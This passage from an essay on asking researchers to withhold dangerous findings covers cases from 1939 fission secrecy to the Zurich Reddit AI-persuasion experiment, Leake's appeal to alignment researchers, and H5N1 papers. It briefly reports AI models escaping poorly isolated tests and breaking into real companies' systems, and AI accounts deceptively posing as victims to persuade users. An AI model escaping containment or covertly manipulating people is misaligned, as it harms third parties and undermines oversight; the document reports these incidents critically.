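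By then Szilard, Fermi and their colleagues at Columbia University had found similar evidence. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to keep the results secret. Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority's decision and asked the journal to delay the papers.

When Fermi learned of the French publication, he thought there was no longer any secret to keep. Szilard replied that the most important number was still unpublished. He argued that if the Americans kept silent, Joliot would eventually have to cooperate, because they would see his results and he could not see theirs. Fermi and Szilard left the decision to George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department.

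Szilard and his friends acted without waiting for Pegram. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf cabled his friend Hans Halban, who worked with Joliot. He proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. The proposal addressed two of the holders' main concerns, credit and access to one another's work, and most of the people who heard it agreed.

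| Physicists | Response in spring 1939 |
|---|---|
| Enrico Fermi, New York | Opposed secrecy but agreed to follow the majority |
| Richard Roberts's group, Washington | Promised to withhold future papers |
| Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, Britain | Promised support |
| Niels Bohr, visiting from Denmark | Doubted that secrecy would work but went along |
| Frédéric Joliot's group, Paris | Refused |

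The French group cabled back around 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because American newspapers had already heard about Roberts's work. Szilard answered that Roberts had observed something different and harmless, and that his group had now agreed to cooperate. Joliot replied that he had considered the question and wanted to publish.

He wrote to Szilard on 19 April to explain that he had been very embarrassed, since he was certainly one of the first to understand Szilard's reasons. But other laboratories were also working on the problem, he wrote, and both scientific journals and newspapers had already explained how much energy might be released. He supported an agreement in principle, provided that it covered every laboratory likely to do such work.

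Joliot called these his only reasons. According to Weart, the group later remembered several more. Joliot disliked scientific secrecy, and the group feared that rivals would publish first, which could make it harder to raise money for nuclear power research. They also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented promise when the request came, as far as they knew, from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more convincing. Weisskopf's friendship with Halban ensured that somebody would read the cable, but it gave the French no reason to believe that the other laboratories would keep quiet.

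An American news service made matters worse by mistakenly describing the French discovery as a confirmation of Roberts's work, so the group probably thought that Americans were already taking the credit.

Pegram soon decided that secrecy was hopeless, and the Columbia papers appeared. Szilard later blamed a misunderstanding. Rabi had found that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, knew about the Columbia results, and concluded that they had leaked. But Szilard himself had told Goldhaber and sworn him to secrecy. Pegram's decision may have had as much to do with the French refusal, but Szilard could have prevented the confusion by telling his colleagues which people he had told.

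On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of the number Szilard had most wanted to keep secret. Weart found that it prompted scientists in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union to alert their governments. German scientists had helped discover fission, so they might well have recognised the danger without Joliot's paper. Still, a few months' delay could have mattered with war so close.

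### How the physicists' second attempt succeeded

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany withheld their research on fission, but American physicists mostly kept publishing. Szilard asked a new government committee to help, and suggested paying young physicists who agreed not to publish, since they would lose a chance to make their names. In April 1940 an admiral at one of the committee's meetings told him that scientists could censor themselves if they thought it necessary.

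Szilard withheld one of his own papers and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. He then asked Fermi not to publish a measurement that was important for designing a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram, who had changed his mind since the previous year, asked him to keep the result secret. German scientists later got the same measurement wrong and turned to a less practical design. Weart thought publishing the American result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

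Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin who had discussed the problem at length with Szilard, took the decisive step. Around the beginning of June he used his position on the National Research Council, a leading scientific body, to get a committee appointed. On his own initiative he then asked journal editors to send papers on fission to the committee before publishing them. The committee circulated the papers by mail, cleared the harmless ones for publication, and shared the rest with only a limited number of researchers.

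Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. This made it easier for researchers, especially younger ones, to hold back their work. According to Inference (2021), researchers led by Glenn Seaborg sent the *Physical Review* two letters about their discovery of plutonium, but the details did not appear until after the war.

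Within weeks Breit's group controlled the publication of American fission research, although the United States was not yet at war and no government officials took part. Breit's effort had important advantages over Szilard's earlier one, because he could reach many researchers through a few editors and he treated all the researchers alike. But France was falling to the German army when Breit made his request, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told him that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Anyone who copies Breit's procedure without a similar emergency should expect many more refusals.

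### How private requests fail

When several groups have the same finding and one refuses to withhold it, the others can lose the credit without preventing the harm, and they will be less willing to wait next time. A requester can reduce this risk by asking for conditional promises, such as "we will wait until June if the other two groups do". Joliot said he would have supported an agreement that covered everyone. But someone has to keep a list of the groups and tell them promptly who has agreed. After his first letter, Szilard was silent for so long that the French could assume the plan had been abandoned.

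A requester can also overlook a researcher who doesn't know that a result is dangerous. In June 1940 Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley published a discovery without realising that it bore directly on one route to an atomic bomb. Other scientists, including some in Britain, protested only after the paper had appeared. The same could easily happen in AI if a group publishes a small improvement in training without realising that it solves another group's problem.

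Information can leak without anyone breaking a promise. A science writer who kept in touch with the Columbia physicists noticed their excitement, and in February 1939 he wrote about an explosive chain reaction in a news release. Today, a holder may forward a request to a co-author, who posts it in a laboratory chat without realising that it was confidential. Limiting the recipients and stating clearly who may see the message make this less likely, but the requester should still write every message assuming it may become public.

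If researchers agree to withhold results, others can still learn something from the absence of publications. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov reportedly noticed in 1942 that articles on nuclear research had disappeared from foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin recommending that the Soviet Union start building one.

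The Nuclear Museum also records that Flerov wrote to Stalin and the physicist Igor Kurchatov that year in support of nuclear research, but it doesn't confirm what prompted the letters. The bookseller JF Ptak Science Books describes a different silence, about a discovery by Flerov and a colleague that the *Physical Review* published in 1940. By its account, the discovery should have interested hundreds of physicists but vanished from public view after publication.

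Even if Flerov did notice the missing articles, he noticed them about two years after Breit's group began its work. Scientific Russia says that the army recalled him from the front in 1943 because Soviet intelligence had confirmed that the West had a nuclear project, so the missing articles were not the only clue. American scientists also gained time by withholding the details of their work, even if doing so revealed their interest in the subject.

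An AI laboratory's competitors could notice a gap in its publications sooner, because researchers post preprints so often. If a team that published on one subject every month suddenly stopped, other specialists might wonder what it had found. The team can make the gap less obvious by continuing to publish harmless work on the subject. Withholding one appendix also leaves a much smaller gap than withholding every paper.

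### Who checks the requester

People who ask in private can influence what the public learns without having to justify the request publicly. They may be wrong and never hear from anyone who could correct them, or they may be dishonest and present a commercial interest as concern for safety.

A well-meaning requester can still mislead the person holding a result. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper that described the easiest route to an atomic bomb, though Turner didn't realise it. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, which implied that officials were arranging to withhold such work. The government had actually left the matter to the physicists a month earlier. Turner agreed to wait, and Weart thought it was good that he did. But Turner may have agreed partly because of official support that didn't exist, and because the exchange was private, nobody else could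 correct him.

The best reply to this objection is that outsiders can still judge a private request later. They may have to wait because an open debate at the start might spread a dangerous finding. Meanwhile, the holder of the finding can refuse the request, consult others or publish. Breit's group offered some protection of this kind, since several physicists commented on each paper and the authors could expect eventual publication.

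That is a good answer when a colleague asks for three weeks to repair a flaw. It is much less convincing when the delay has no end date, because the later scrutiny may never come. It also fails when the person asking controls the researcher's job or funding, since a doctoral student is not really free to refuse a future employer.

A requester can partly address the problem by declaring any personal or commercial interest and encouraging the holder to consult someone independent. They can also keep a dated record of what they asked for and why, which either side may publish once the danger has passed. Szilard kept his letters and cables to Joliot, so historians can compare what he asked for with what the French group said at the time and remembered later.

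## Asking in public

Making a request public lets outsiders judge it while the researchers can still act on it, but every reader also learns that somebody wants a finding withheld. In spring 2025, the moderators of an online debating forum privately asked researchers not to publish a paper. The researchers refused, and the moderators went public a few weeks later. The public request stopped the paper, although its main result still spread.

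### The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

People on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView post an opinion, invite others to argue them out of it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there to see how often a language model could earn a delta. Jaidka and Ahmed report in *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) that an archive later released by the moderators contained 1,532 comments from 33 accounts. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

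The forum banned AI-written comments, and the researchers had asked neither the moderators nor the users for permission. A university ethics committee that received the project in April 2024 had warned them that the study was "exceptionally challenging". It advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, as Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reported. The advice was not binding.

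On 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, the researchers told the moderators about it. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The university formally warned the principal investigator but replied that it had no say over publication. It also disagreed with the request, writing that the project had produced important insights at minimal risk, so "suppressing publication is not proportionate to the importance of the insights".

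The moderators may have asked the wrong party. The university later said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before starting the study, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. If so, only the researchers could decide whether to publish.

On Saturday 26 April the moderators described the experiment in a long public post, which had about 1,500 comments by Monday. On Monday evening Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company would send the university and the researchers "formal legal demands". Soon afterwards the university announced that the researchers had decided "on their own accord" not to publish, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported. The researchers also apologised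 to the forum and promised to stop using the data.

It is hard to tell which part of the reaction changed the researchers' minds. In their apology they wrote that the community's disappointment had made them regret the discomfort they might have caused. But Reddit had also just threatened them with legal action. The company said it had not known about the experiment beforehand, so the moderators' post may have mattered most because it brought Reddit in on their side.

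### An objection about consent

The moderators objected mainly to how the researchers had obtained the result, rather than to what anyone might do with it. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum was happy to help researchers who asked first, and pointed to a list of studies the forum had taken part in. The moderators also contrasted the Zurich experiment with a test by OpenAI, which had used a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions to measure how persuasive its models were. If they had mainly feared persuasive AI, OpenAI's test should have worried them at least as much, since OpenAI builds the models.

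404 Media printed a prompt in which the researchers told a model to infer users' personal details from their posting history. They also falsely told it that the users had given informed consent.

The moderators had one reason that concerned the future. They feared that publication would encourage more unethical experiments on online communities, according to The Decoder. In Bostrom's terms this is a template hazard, because the danger comes from an example that others might copy. In its reply, the university weighed the value of the results against the risk to the people in the experiment. This did not address the moderators' fear, because a paper can set a bad example even if the experiment harmed none of its participants.

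A milder request might have addressed part of the complaint. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, explained that researchers can sometimes study people without their consent if no other method would answer the question and the knowledge is worth it. They must then tell the participants as soon as possible, explain why, and let them withdraw their data. She would also have required the moderators' permission in advance.

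The moderators could have asked the researchers to contact everyone who had replied to one of the accounts, remove the data of anyone who objected, and publish the rest. This would have respected the users' wishes, though belatedly. It would still have set a bad example, because the researchers would have broken the rules and published a paper anyway.

Minna Lyons of Liverpool John Moores University and her colleagues retracted a paper after "extensive complaints" and discussions with other researchers and people with lived experience, according to Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?*. The article also cites a 2021 review in which only 13.9% of the studies examined mentioned an ethics board or anything similar. A community that objects to a study may therefore find no ethics board to write to and have to appeal to the authors, the journal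 or the public instead.

### How far the Zurich findings spread

The researchers had already shared a summary of their results online when the moderators' post became news. The summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that 3% of human replies earned a delta, compared with 9% of comments from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas before, and 17% of AI comments based only on the original post. The rate was 18% when the model also had guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, so this profiling, which caused much of the anger, made almost no measurable difference.

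The decision not to publish stopped the full paper, but the summary and the comments remained available.

| Date | What readers could find |
|---|---|
| Late April 2025 | The researchers' summary on Google Drive, news reports about it, and one of the prompts |
| 30 April 2025 | Retraction Watch's copy of the summary, after the original went offline |
| August 2025 | An interview in Horizons whose introduction repeated the main result |
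| June 2026 | Jaidka and Ahmed's analysis of the comments, with a public dataset |

The public call would have failed as a way to keep the result from people who want to manipulate others, since anyone could learn that AI comments had apparently persuaded people three to six times as often as human ones. The Decoder wrote that if the researchers had wanted to raise awareness of such manipulation, they had probably succeeded.

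The publicity may have added less than this suggests. According to the summary, the AI came close to thresholds that experts associate with existential risk, and a paper with that claim might well have made headlines anyway. Nobody knows how many people would have read it if the moderators had stayed silent.

Withholding the paper also left a striking figure in circulation without the evidence needed to check it. Four months later, Horizons reported that the researchers had "found" the AI to be three to six times more successful. The researchers had commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they discarded posts that were later deleted. Reviewers would probably have asked whether the other 583 discussions had gone differently. They might also have asked what a delta measures, since a user can award one for a clever argument and still hold their original view the next day.

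Some material did stay private. The archive that Jaidka and Ahmed studied doesn't record which model wrote each comment, or under which of the three conditions. They found that 67% of the comments either referred to the reader's identity or claimed one for the writer, and that almost two thirds appealed to personal experience. But they studied only the text of the comments, so they did not establish which of these tactics changed anyone's mind.

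The moderators who asked the university to block the paper also published the archive of comments behind it, with Reddit's authorisation. This makes sense if their complaint was about consent. They presumably wanted users to know what had happened to them, and weren't trying to hide that AI can write a persuasive comment.

Other researchers were studying the same subject without deceiving a forum. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined earlier experiments and found insufficient evidence of an overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reported an AI advantage from four experiments in which every participant gave informed consent. The participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI, so some concealment is compatible with consent.

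Participants in these later experiments, however, knew they were in a study. The Zurich team had used Reddit because people may behave differently when they know they are being observed. The withheld paper therefore contained evidence that the later experiments do not fully replace, even if the researchers should not have gathered it that way.

The public complaint also changed some institutions, whereas the private one had produced only the formal warning. The ethics committee announced that it would review studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before researchers experiment on them. A month after the moderators' post, Reddit was doing more to verify that users are human, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025).

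Some critics of the experiment worried about a backlash against research in general. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, whose statement appears in the AI Incident Database as *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), had no doubt that the experiment was unethical. But it warned that companies use such scandals as an excuse to restrict public-interest research while they experiment on their own users. It asked ethics boards, journal editors and reviewers to be more vigilant, and regulators and companies to support transparency about experiments on the public. It did not ask anyone to suppress the Zurich results.

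### Tamsin Leake's appeal to a whole field

In 2024 Tamsin Leake, who works on AI alignment, publicly asked people to stop publishing ideas, insights and research about AI. Many alignment researchers fear that somebody will build a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, before anyone knows how to align it. Leake wanted them to share their work only in private, with other alignment researchers they trusted. She admitted that no system for this existed yet. Until one did, she said, they should keep their ideas to themselves, and anyone who found that too hard should stop thinking about AI.

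Leake argued that alignment researchers are in a race against a far larger and better-funded group of people trying to build a superintelligence. A published result can help both groups, so she said researchers should ask whether it helps alignment more than capabilities. She thought almost nothing passes this test. For example, she expected that if OpenAI learned more about what happens inside its models, it would use the knowledge to build stronger ones sooner.

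She also argued that alignment researchers tend to be better at working things out for themselves, so they would gain less from reading each other's papers than their competitors would. This is one of the weaker steps in her argument, because a researcher can reason well and still need somebody else's results.

Leake answered several excuses for publishing. To researchers who say an idea is already public, she replied that publicity is a matter of degree and that drawing more attention to a half-known idea can still do harm. To those who say their own contribution is too small to matter, she replied that many small contributions add up. She conceded that withholding results would slow alignment research too, but she still preferred it to the existing situation because alignment needs more time and every delay to its competitors helps.

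Some researchers publish a dangerous idea but label it as dangerous. Leake argued that the label still points people to the idea, since they learn that it is powerful. Any public call that names a paper has the same problem. Leake avoided it by naming no dangerous idea, but this left her readers to decide what the request covered.

### Replies to Leake

The post received 61 comments, and one commenter observed that most of them disagreed with her conclusion. The audience was tiny compared with that of the Zurich case, but it included people who do the kind of research she wanted to keep private. Discussing the post couldn't have spread a dangerous finding, because the post didn't contain one.

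Several commenters thought Leake overestimated how easily a published idea helps capabilities. One pointed out that useful ideas are hard to find and that researchers ignore most ideas they read because there are far too many to try. They lack knowledge of which ideas work. An outsider's suggestion changes little unless convincing experiments support it or the outsider has a strong reputation.

This reply suggests a narrower rule. Another commenter, who largely agreed with it, said that someone who had found a cheap way to improve training, and had confirmed it in experiments, should reconsider publishing. An untested idea about how models might work would not need the same caution. Someone asking a researcher to withhold a paper could check whether the draft contains results that would save a laboratory from having to test the idea itself.

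Commenters also argued that secrecy damages thinking. Researchers who are afraid to discuss capabilities may become afraid to think about them, and then understand less about the systems they want to make safe. If they keep an idea secret without testing it, they may also go on believing it is brilliant. One commenter argued that alignment researchers especially need criticism because they often lack a standard test of whether an idea works. A capability researcher, by contrast, can change a training method and see whether the model's score improves.

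One commenter argued that if safety researchers stopped publishing, they could slow their own work far more than they could slow capabilities research. He assumed that more than ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety, and that both groups are equally able. On those assumptions, even if every safety researcher switched to improving capabilities, progress there would speed up by less than 10%. He compared this with a 50% slowdown in safety research if not publishing halved the researchers' pace.

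The 50% figure and equal ability were both assumptions. Another participant replied that safety research can help capabilities out of proportion to the number of people doing it. His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it to give better ones. He credited this method with turning OpenAI's text predictors into a widely useful product. The first commenter doubted this. If it is right, an average over all safety papers would hide the few that matter most, and asking for one of those few to be withheld would make more sense than appealing to everyone.

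The critics wanted Leake to identify safety publications that had sped up capabilities. A supporter replied that naming papers that should have stayed private would defeat the purpose. One critic suggested that a trusted third party could verify such a list without publishing it. Without an arrangement like this, someone who publicly calls for silence may have to leave out the best evidence for it.

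Participants also disagreed about who should count as a trusted researcher. One critic said it was hard to draw that boundary without being self-serving or hostile to science as a whole. He asked whether Leake's objection would extend to people who build music generators, which attract money to AI, or to those who model how primates see, and whether Alan Turing should have published.

The same difficulty arose within alignment research. When someone asked what was safe to publish, Leake suggested work on which goals an AI system should have, including decision theory and research on agency. Another participant objected that even the word "agency" could help capability researchers. So two people who both favoured more secrecy could disagree about whether to keep the same paper private.

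Leake later explained that she had wanted people to weigh the harm of publishing, since many of them published by default. Several critics did not object to that. One called it perfectly reasonable to avoid publishing things that help capabilities more than alignment, but opposed a general preference for silence when the balance is unclear. She might have got more agreement by asking researchers to consult one colleague before posting a new result. They could have done that the same week and later reported whether it had changed their plans. Her actual request named no paper and set no date, so it is much harder to tell whether anyone published less because of it.

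### Open letters in 2026

Two prominent open letters on AI in 2026 asked for slower development, safer testing or more disclosure, rather than asking researchers to withhold results. In July the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked for tools to control the speed of automated AI development. In October a group of scientists asked organisations to contain models that can carry out cyberattacks. UA.News gave an early count of the signatories in *More than 200 experts urge isolating cyber-capable AI models from the internet*, and Infocom reported 499, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

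The signatories of the October letter, which has no legal force, wanted developers and testers to initially keep such models off the internet by default. They also proposed an international body to set containment standards and keep a record of failures. Organisations would have to report incidents to this body, and the public would learn of them later.

The letter followed several incidents in which models escaped badly isolated tests. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems. Two of those companies learned of the break-in from Anthropic. If Anthropic had stayed silent, they would not have known about it, and other laboratories would have had less chance to learn from the mistake.

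The proposal still includes a delay, since the body would hear of each incident before the public did. This resembles telling a software company about a flaw before publishing it. An incident report can also state which safeguard failed and who was affected without including the commands a model used. Someone could therefore sign the letter and separately ask a laboratory to withhold the details of an attack without contradicting themselves.

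However, anyone who cites these letters to support a withholding request should be careful, because the signatories have not said that researchers should publish less, even if they worry about the same models. A holder who looks up the October letter will find a demand for more transparency.

### What a public call can do

A public call to withhold results can affect later findings, even if it comes too late for the one that prompted it. The Zurich committee's plan to consult online communities could affect studies by researchers uninvolved in the Reddit experiment. If the experiment's researchers had quietly agreed in March not to publish, the committee would have had less reason to change its procedure, and other researchers would not have seen what happens when someone ignores the committee's advice.

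Asking in public can also recruit allies, though they bring their own aims. The moderators wanted to protect their forum and keep working with researchers who asked first. Reddit wanted to hold the researchers accountable, and the Coalition wanted to prevent a general clampdown. Once the story was public, the moderators could not control what the others demanded. The researchers kept their names secret for fear of reprisals, according to Swissinfo. A requester should consider possible reprisals before publishing an accusation, particularly if the holder is a student whose name will be widely known.

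Finally, a public call can reach people the requester has never heard of. Shlegeris found Leahy only because Leahy had announced his plan, but a public appeal can also reach a researcher who has a dangerous result and has told nobody. That researcher has to recognise the result from the appeal's description, though, and a description precise enough for that may also help a misuser work out where to look.

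One way to avoid publicizing a finding is to publish an offer of advice instead. In an online discussion about guidelines for alignment research, a participant suggested a public list of trusted people willing to give feedback in confidence. A researcher with a worrying result could then contact one of them, and nobody would have to announce the result. The list would only help researchers who already suspect a problem.

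One participant in the same discussion warned that researchers become defensive about their work when outsiders push guidelines on their field, and wanted everyone affected to help write the rules. The person who had proposed the guidelines answered that they were for herself and like-minded colleagues. She was mostly uninterested in the wider AI community's opinion, because that was the community she wanted to keep things from. Her position is consistent, since people can hardly consult those they are hiding something from, but rules written this way are unlikely to persuade anyone outside the group.

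Leake's appeal provoked some of this defensiveness. One critic mocked what he saw as a division between good alignment researchers and evil capability researchers, and another participant complained that the argument had turned to status. Some of the discussion was then about who was being insulted rather than whether a particular kind of paper was dangerous.

The Zurich researchers reacted differently. In their first message to the moderators they defended the study as crucial "even if it meant disobeying the rules", but they gave in within days of the public post. Their anonymity may have made this easier, since they could back down without embarrassing themselves in front of colleagues. They had also broken a rule, and admitted it. A researcher who has followed every rule but disagrees about the danger has much less reason to apologise, and may respond to a public accusation by defending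 the paper in public.

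## Asking through journals, conferences and governments

Someone who wants a finding withheld can also take the request to a third party, such as a journal editor, a conference, a government agency or a company's security team. These intermediaries often have authority the requester lacks. A journal can hold back a paper it has not yet published, and researchers who would ignore a stranger's email usually answer their editor. The intermediary may also know experts who can check whether the danger is real, and may be able to store the withheld part and pass it on to people who need it.

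Asking through a journal, conference or government takes time, and more people learn of the finding along the way. An editor consults reviewers, and an agency consults its lawyers and its press office. Governments also tend to make their requests public. The best-documented cases come from outside AI, so they are only analogies.

### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists use ferrets to study how flu might spread among people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, but it did not pass from person to person. Fouchier called his virus "probably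 one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", and journalists covered the story eagerly, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*.

Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had submitted a paper on similar work to *Nature*. The US government, which had funded both studies, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review them. This panel of independent experts had no legal power over publication. It unanimously recommended that the journals leave out whatever others would need to repeat the experiments, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

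The board made this request to *Science* orally on 30 November and in writing the next day, according to Bionity's *Science Editor-in-Chief Bruce Alberts on Publication of H5N1 Avian Influenza Research* (2011). On 20 December the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the research, announced the request publicly. CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) called the request unprecedented.

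Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reported that both journals agreed in principle to redact the papers if the government found a way to share the missing details. According to National Geographic's *Should the new flu stay secret?*, *Science* wanted a written, transparent plan for giving those details to every responsible scientist who needed them for public health work.

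The government promised to create such a system, but somebody had to decide who qualified and stop those people from passing the details on. The World Health Organization (WHO) could have done this, but it had warned on 30 December that the research could undermine an international agreement on pandemic flu reached earlier that year. Countries where the virus circulates supply samples to foreign laboratories, and might stop if they could not see the results.

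Canadian Poultry's *The U.S. Asks Journals Not to Publish Avian Influenza Studies* carried a Canadian Press interview with Fouchier. He said that if officials took two months to work out a system, his team would probably already have sent the results to those who needed them, especially the collaborators who had supplied the original virus. The board had made its request to the journals, which could control only what they printed. Redacting the paper would not have stopped Fouchier from emailing the full version to his colleagues.

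### Why the board reversed its advice

At a WHO meeting in Geneva in February 2012, Fouchier and Kawaoka presented further unpublished data. At the end of the meeting, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication, according to *One Study, Two Paths*. Both researchers then revised their papers, and the US government asked the board to review them again.

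The board met in private on 29 and 30 March. Members questioned the researchers and heard from flu experts, journal editors and security specialists. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full. Members voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

| Question | The majority | The minority |
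|---|---|---|
| Could somebody soon misuse Fouchier's revised paper? | No, because the mutations it described did not appear to make a virus both airborne and highly dangerous | Yes, because they appeared to do exactly that |
| Would the data help public health? | They might improve surveillance of wild viruses and decisions about vaccines | Perhaps, but not soon, and they could distract from more important natural mutations |
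| What about international cooperation? | Withholding the data could damage it | It was essential, but unlikely to bring the full benefits in the near term |

One board member, Ken Berns of the University of Florida, gave another reason for the reversal. He said the members "found out they couldn't make redaction work", because no good international system existed for sending the details to people who needed them and no agency was willing to run one. The board also called for such a system in its report, but did not give its absence as the reason for the vote.

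Berns was probably right that the missing system mattered, but it cannot be the whole explanation. It affected both papers equally, yet six members opposed publishing one and nobody opposed publishing the other. Those six must also have judged one paper more dangerous. The second review was better informed than the first, unanimous one because the board now had the revised papers and the new data.

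The director of NIH and the US health secretary accepted the advice on 20 April, according to Akst's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, five months after the board's first request. *Science* waited for a decision by Dutch regulators, according to HealthDay's *U.S. gives green light to publish* (2012), and published Fouchier's paper later. The board had insisted that Fouchier add nothing that would enable someone to build a virus both airborne and highly dangerous. Apart from that restriction, the request only delayed publication of the findings.

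It is hard to say how much attention the request itself drew, because Fouchier had already described his virus to the press in alarming terms. The request did make the story partly about censorship, which gave newspapers a second reason to cover it. *Science* eventually devoted a whole issue to H5N1 and let people read it without a subscription, according to the blog emptywheel, so the paper that officials had wanted to shorten was easier to get than most papers in the journal.

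The board complained that it had been consulted too late. It wanted researchers and their funders to identify such problems early in a project, rather than when a manuscript was ready to print. By December 2011 two journals, their reviewers, the board and several government offices all knew about the work, and Fouchier had publicly committed himself to the view that it was important. A funder who had raised concerns before the experiments began would have had far fewer people to persuade.

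### The milk paper of 2005

Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science* during the bird flu dispute, had faced a similar request six years earlier. He was then president of the National Academy of Sciences, a private institution that advises the US government and publishes the journal PNAS. Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University had written a paper for PNAS that modelled a terrorist attack on the American milk supply and suggested ways to prevent one.

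PNAS planned to publish the paper at the end of May 2005. Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the US health department, asked the journal not to publish it and called it a "road map for terrorists", according to CBS News' *Poisoned Milk Report Concerns Feds*. He argued that the paper gave too much detail about weak points in the milk supply.

The objection surprised Wein. He had discussed the work with officials from the health department, the White House and the Department of Homeland Security the previous autumn. Another health official had then asked for a copy, and when Wein heard nothing more, he assumed nobody minded. If the health department had replied, it could have negotiated with Wein and his co-author in private.

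Journalists already had advance copies, and CNN reported the department's protest. On 30 May the *New York Times* also printed an essay by Wein describing the same scenario. The Academy could still delay the technical paper, but a national newspaper had now published the general idea.

Academy officials met the government's experts and learned that dairy companies had improved their pasteurisation since the attacks of September 2001. The authors had not known this, and it meant the country was possibly safer than the paper estimated. Alberts concluded that the paper contained nothing important that terrorists could not already find on the web. He also thought it could help defenders, because many of the protective guidelines were voluntary and state governments needed to know why they mattered.

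PNAS published the paper on 28 June, four weeks late and "as originally accepted" (McCook, *PNAS publishes bioterror paper, after all*). The health department still disagreed, and its spokesman pointed out that it, not the Academy, would have to deal with the consequences of an attack. Wein himself thought the journal had been right to wait and listen. The new biosecurity board that would later review the bird flu papers was due to hold its first meeting two days after publication.

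Earlier secrecy had probably made the paper less accurate. Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association gave the industry's side in the Institute of Medicine's *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply* (2006). He wrote that studies using milk had found that pasteurisation destroyed nearly all the toxin, but Wein had relied on a study of other foods. Detlefsen admitted that the milk studies were not public. If Wein had seen them, he might have reached a less alarming conclusion. A requester who has better evidence may therefore do more good by showing it to the author than by asking for silence.

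Detlefsen also wrote that more than 500 newspapers around the world had carried the story, and that a Google search for "Wein" and "milk" gave 282,000 results. The second number is a poor measure of attention, partly because *Wein* is the German word for wine. Neither number shows how much of the attention came from the government's request and how much from Wein's essay, which would have attracted readers anyway. But officials had wanted fewer people to think about poisoned milk, and their last-minute request clearly did not achieve that.

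Most of the coverage was about the scenario as a security problem, and much less of it was about whether the estimates were right. Milton Leitenberg, an arms control scholar at the University of Maryland, thought Wein had greatly exaggerated how easily terrorists could obtain the toxin. The dispute over secrecy may have made a weak paper look authoritative.

### Cryptography from 1977 to 1981

In the 1970s the US government regarded cryptography, the science of secret codes, as largely its own business. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, did not want foreign governments to learn to make codes it couldn't break. Then in 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the principles of modern cryptography, without having seen any secret material.

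Hellman had tried to avoid trouble by asking the agency which subjects he should stay away from, but its staff would not tell him (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014). Their reluctance is understandable, because readers could have used a list of forbidden subjects to find the valuable ideas. But researchers cannot comply with a request without knowing what it covers.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was about to hold a conference where Hellman's group would present its work. He warned that the institute and the researchers might be breaking arms export laws. Meyer gave only his home address, but two reporters at *Science* discovered where he worked. The NSA's director said the agency had not tried to suppress the research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

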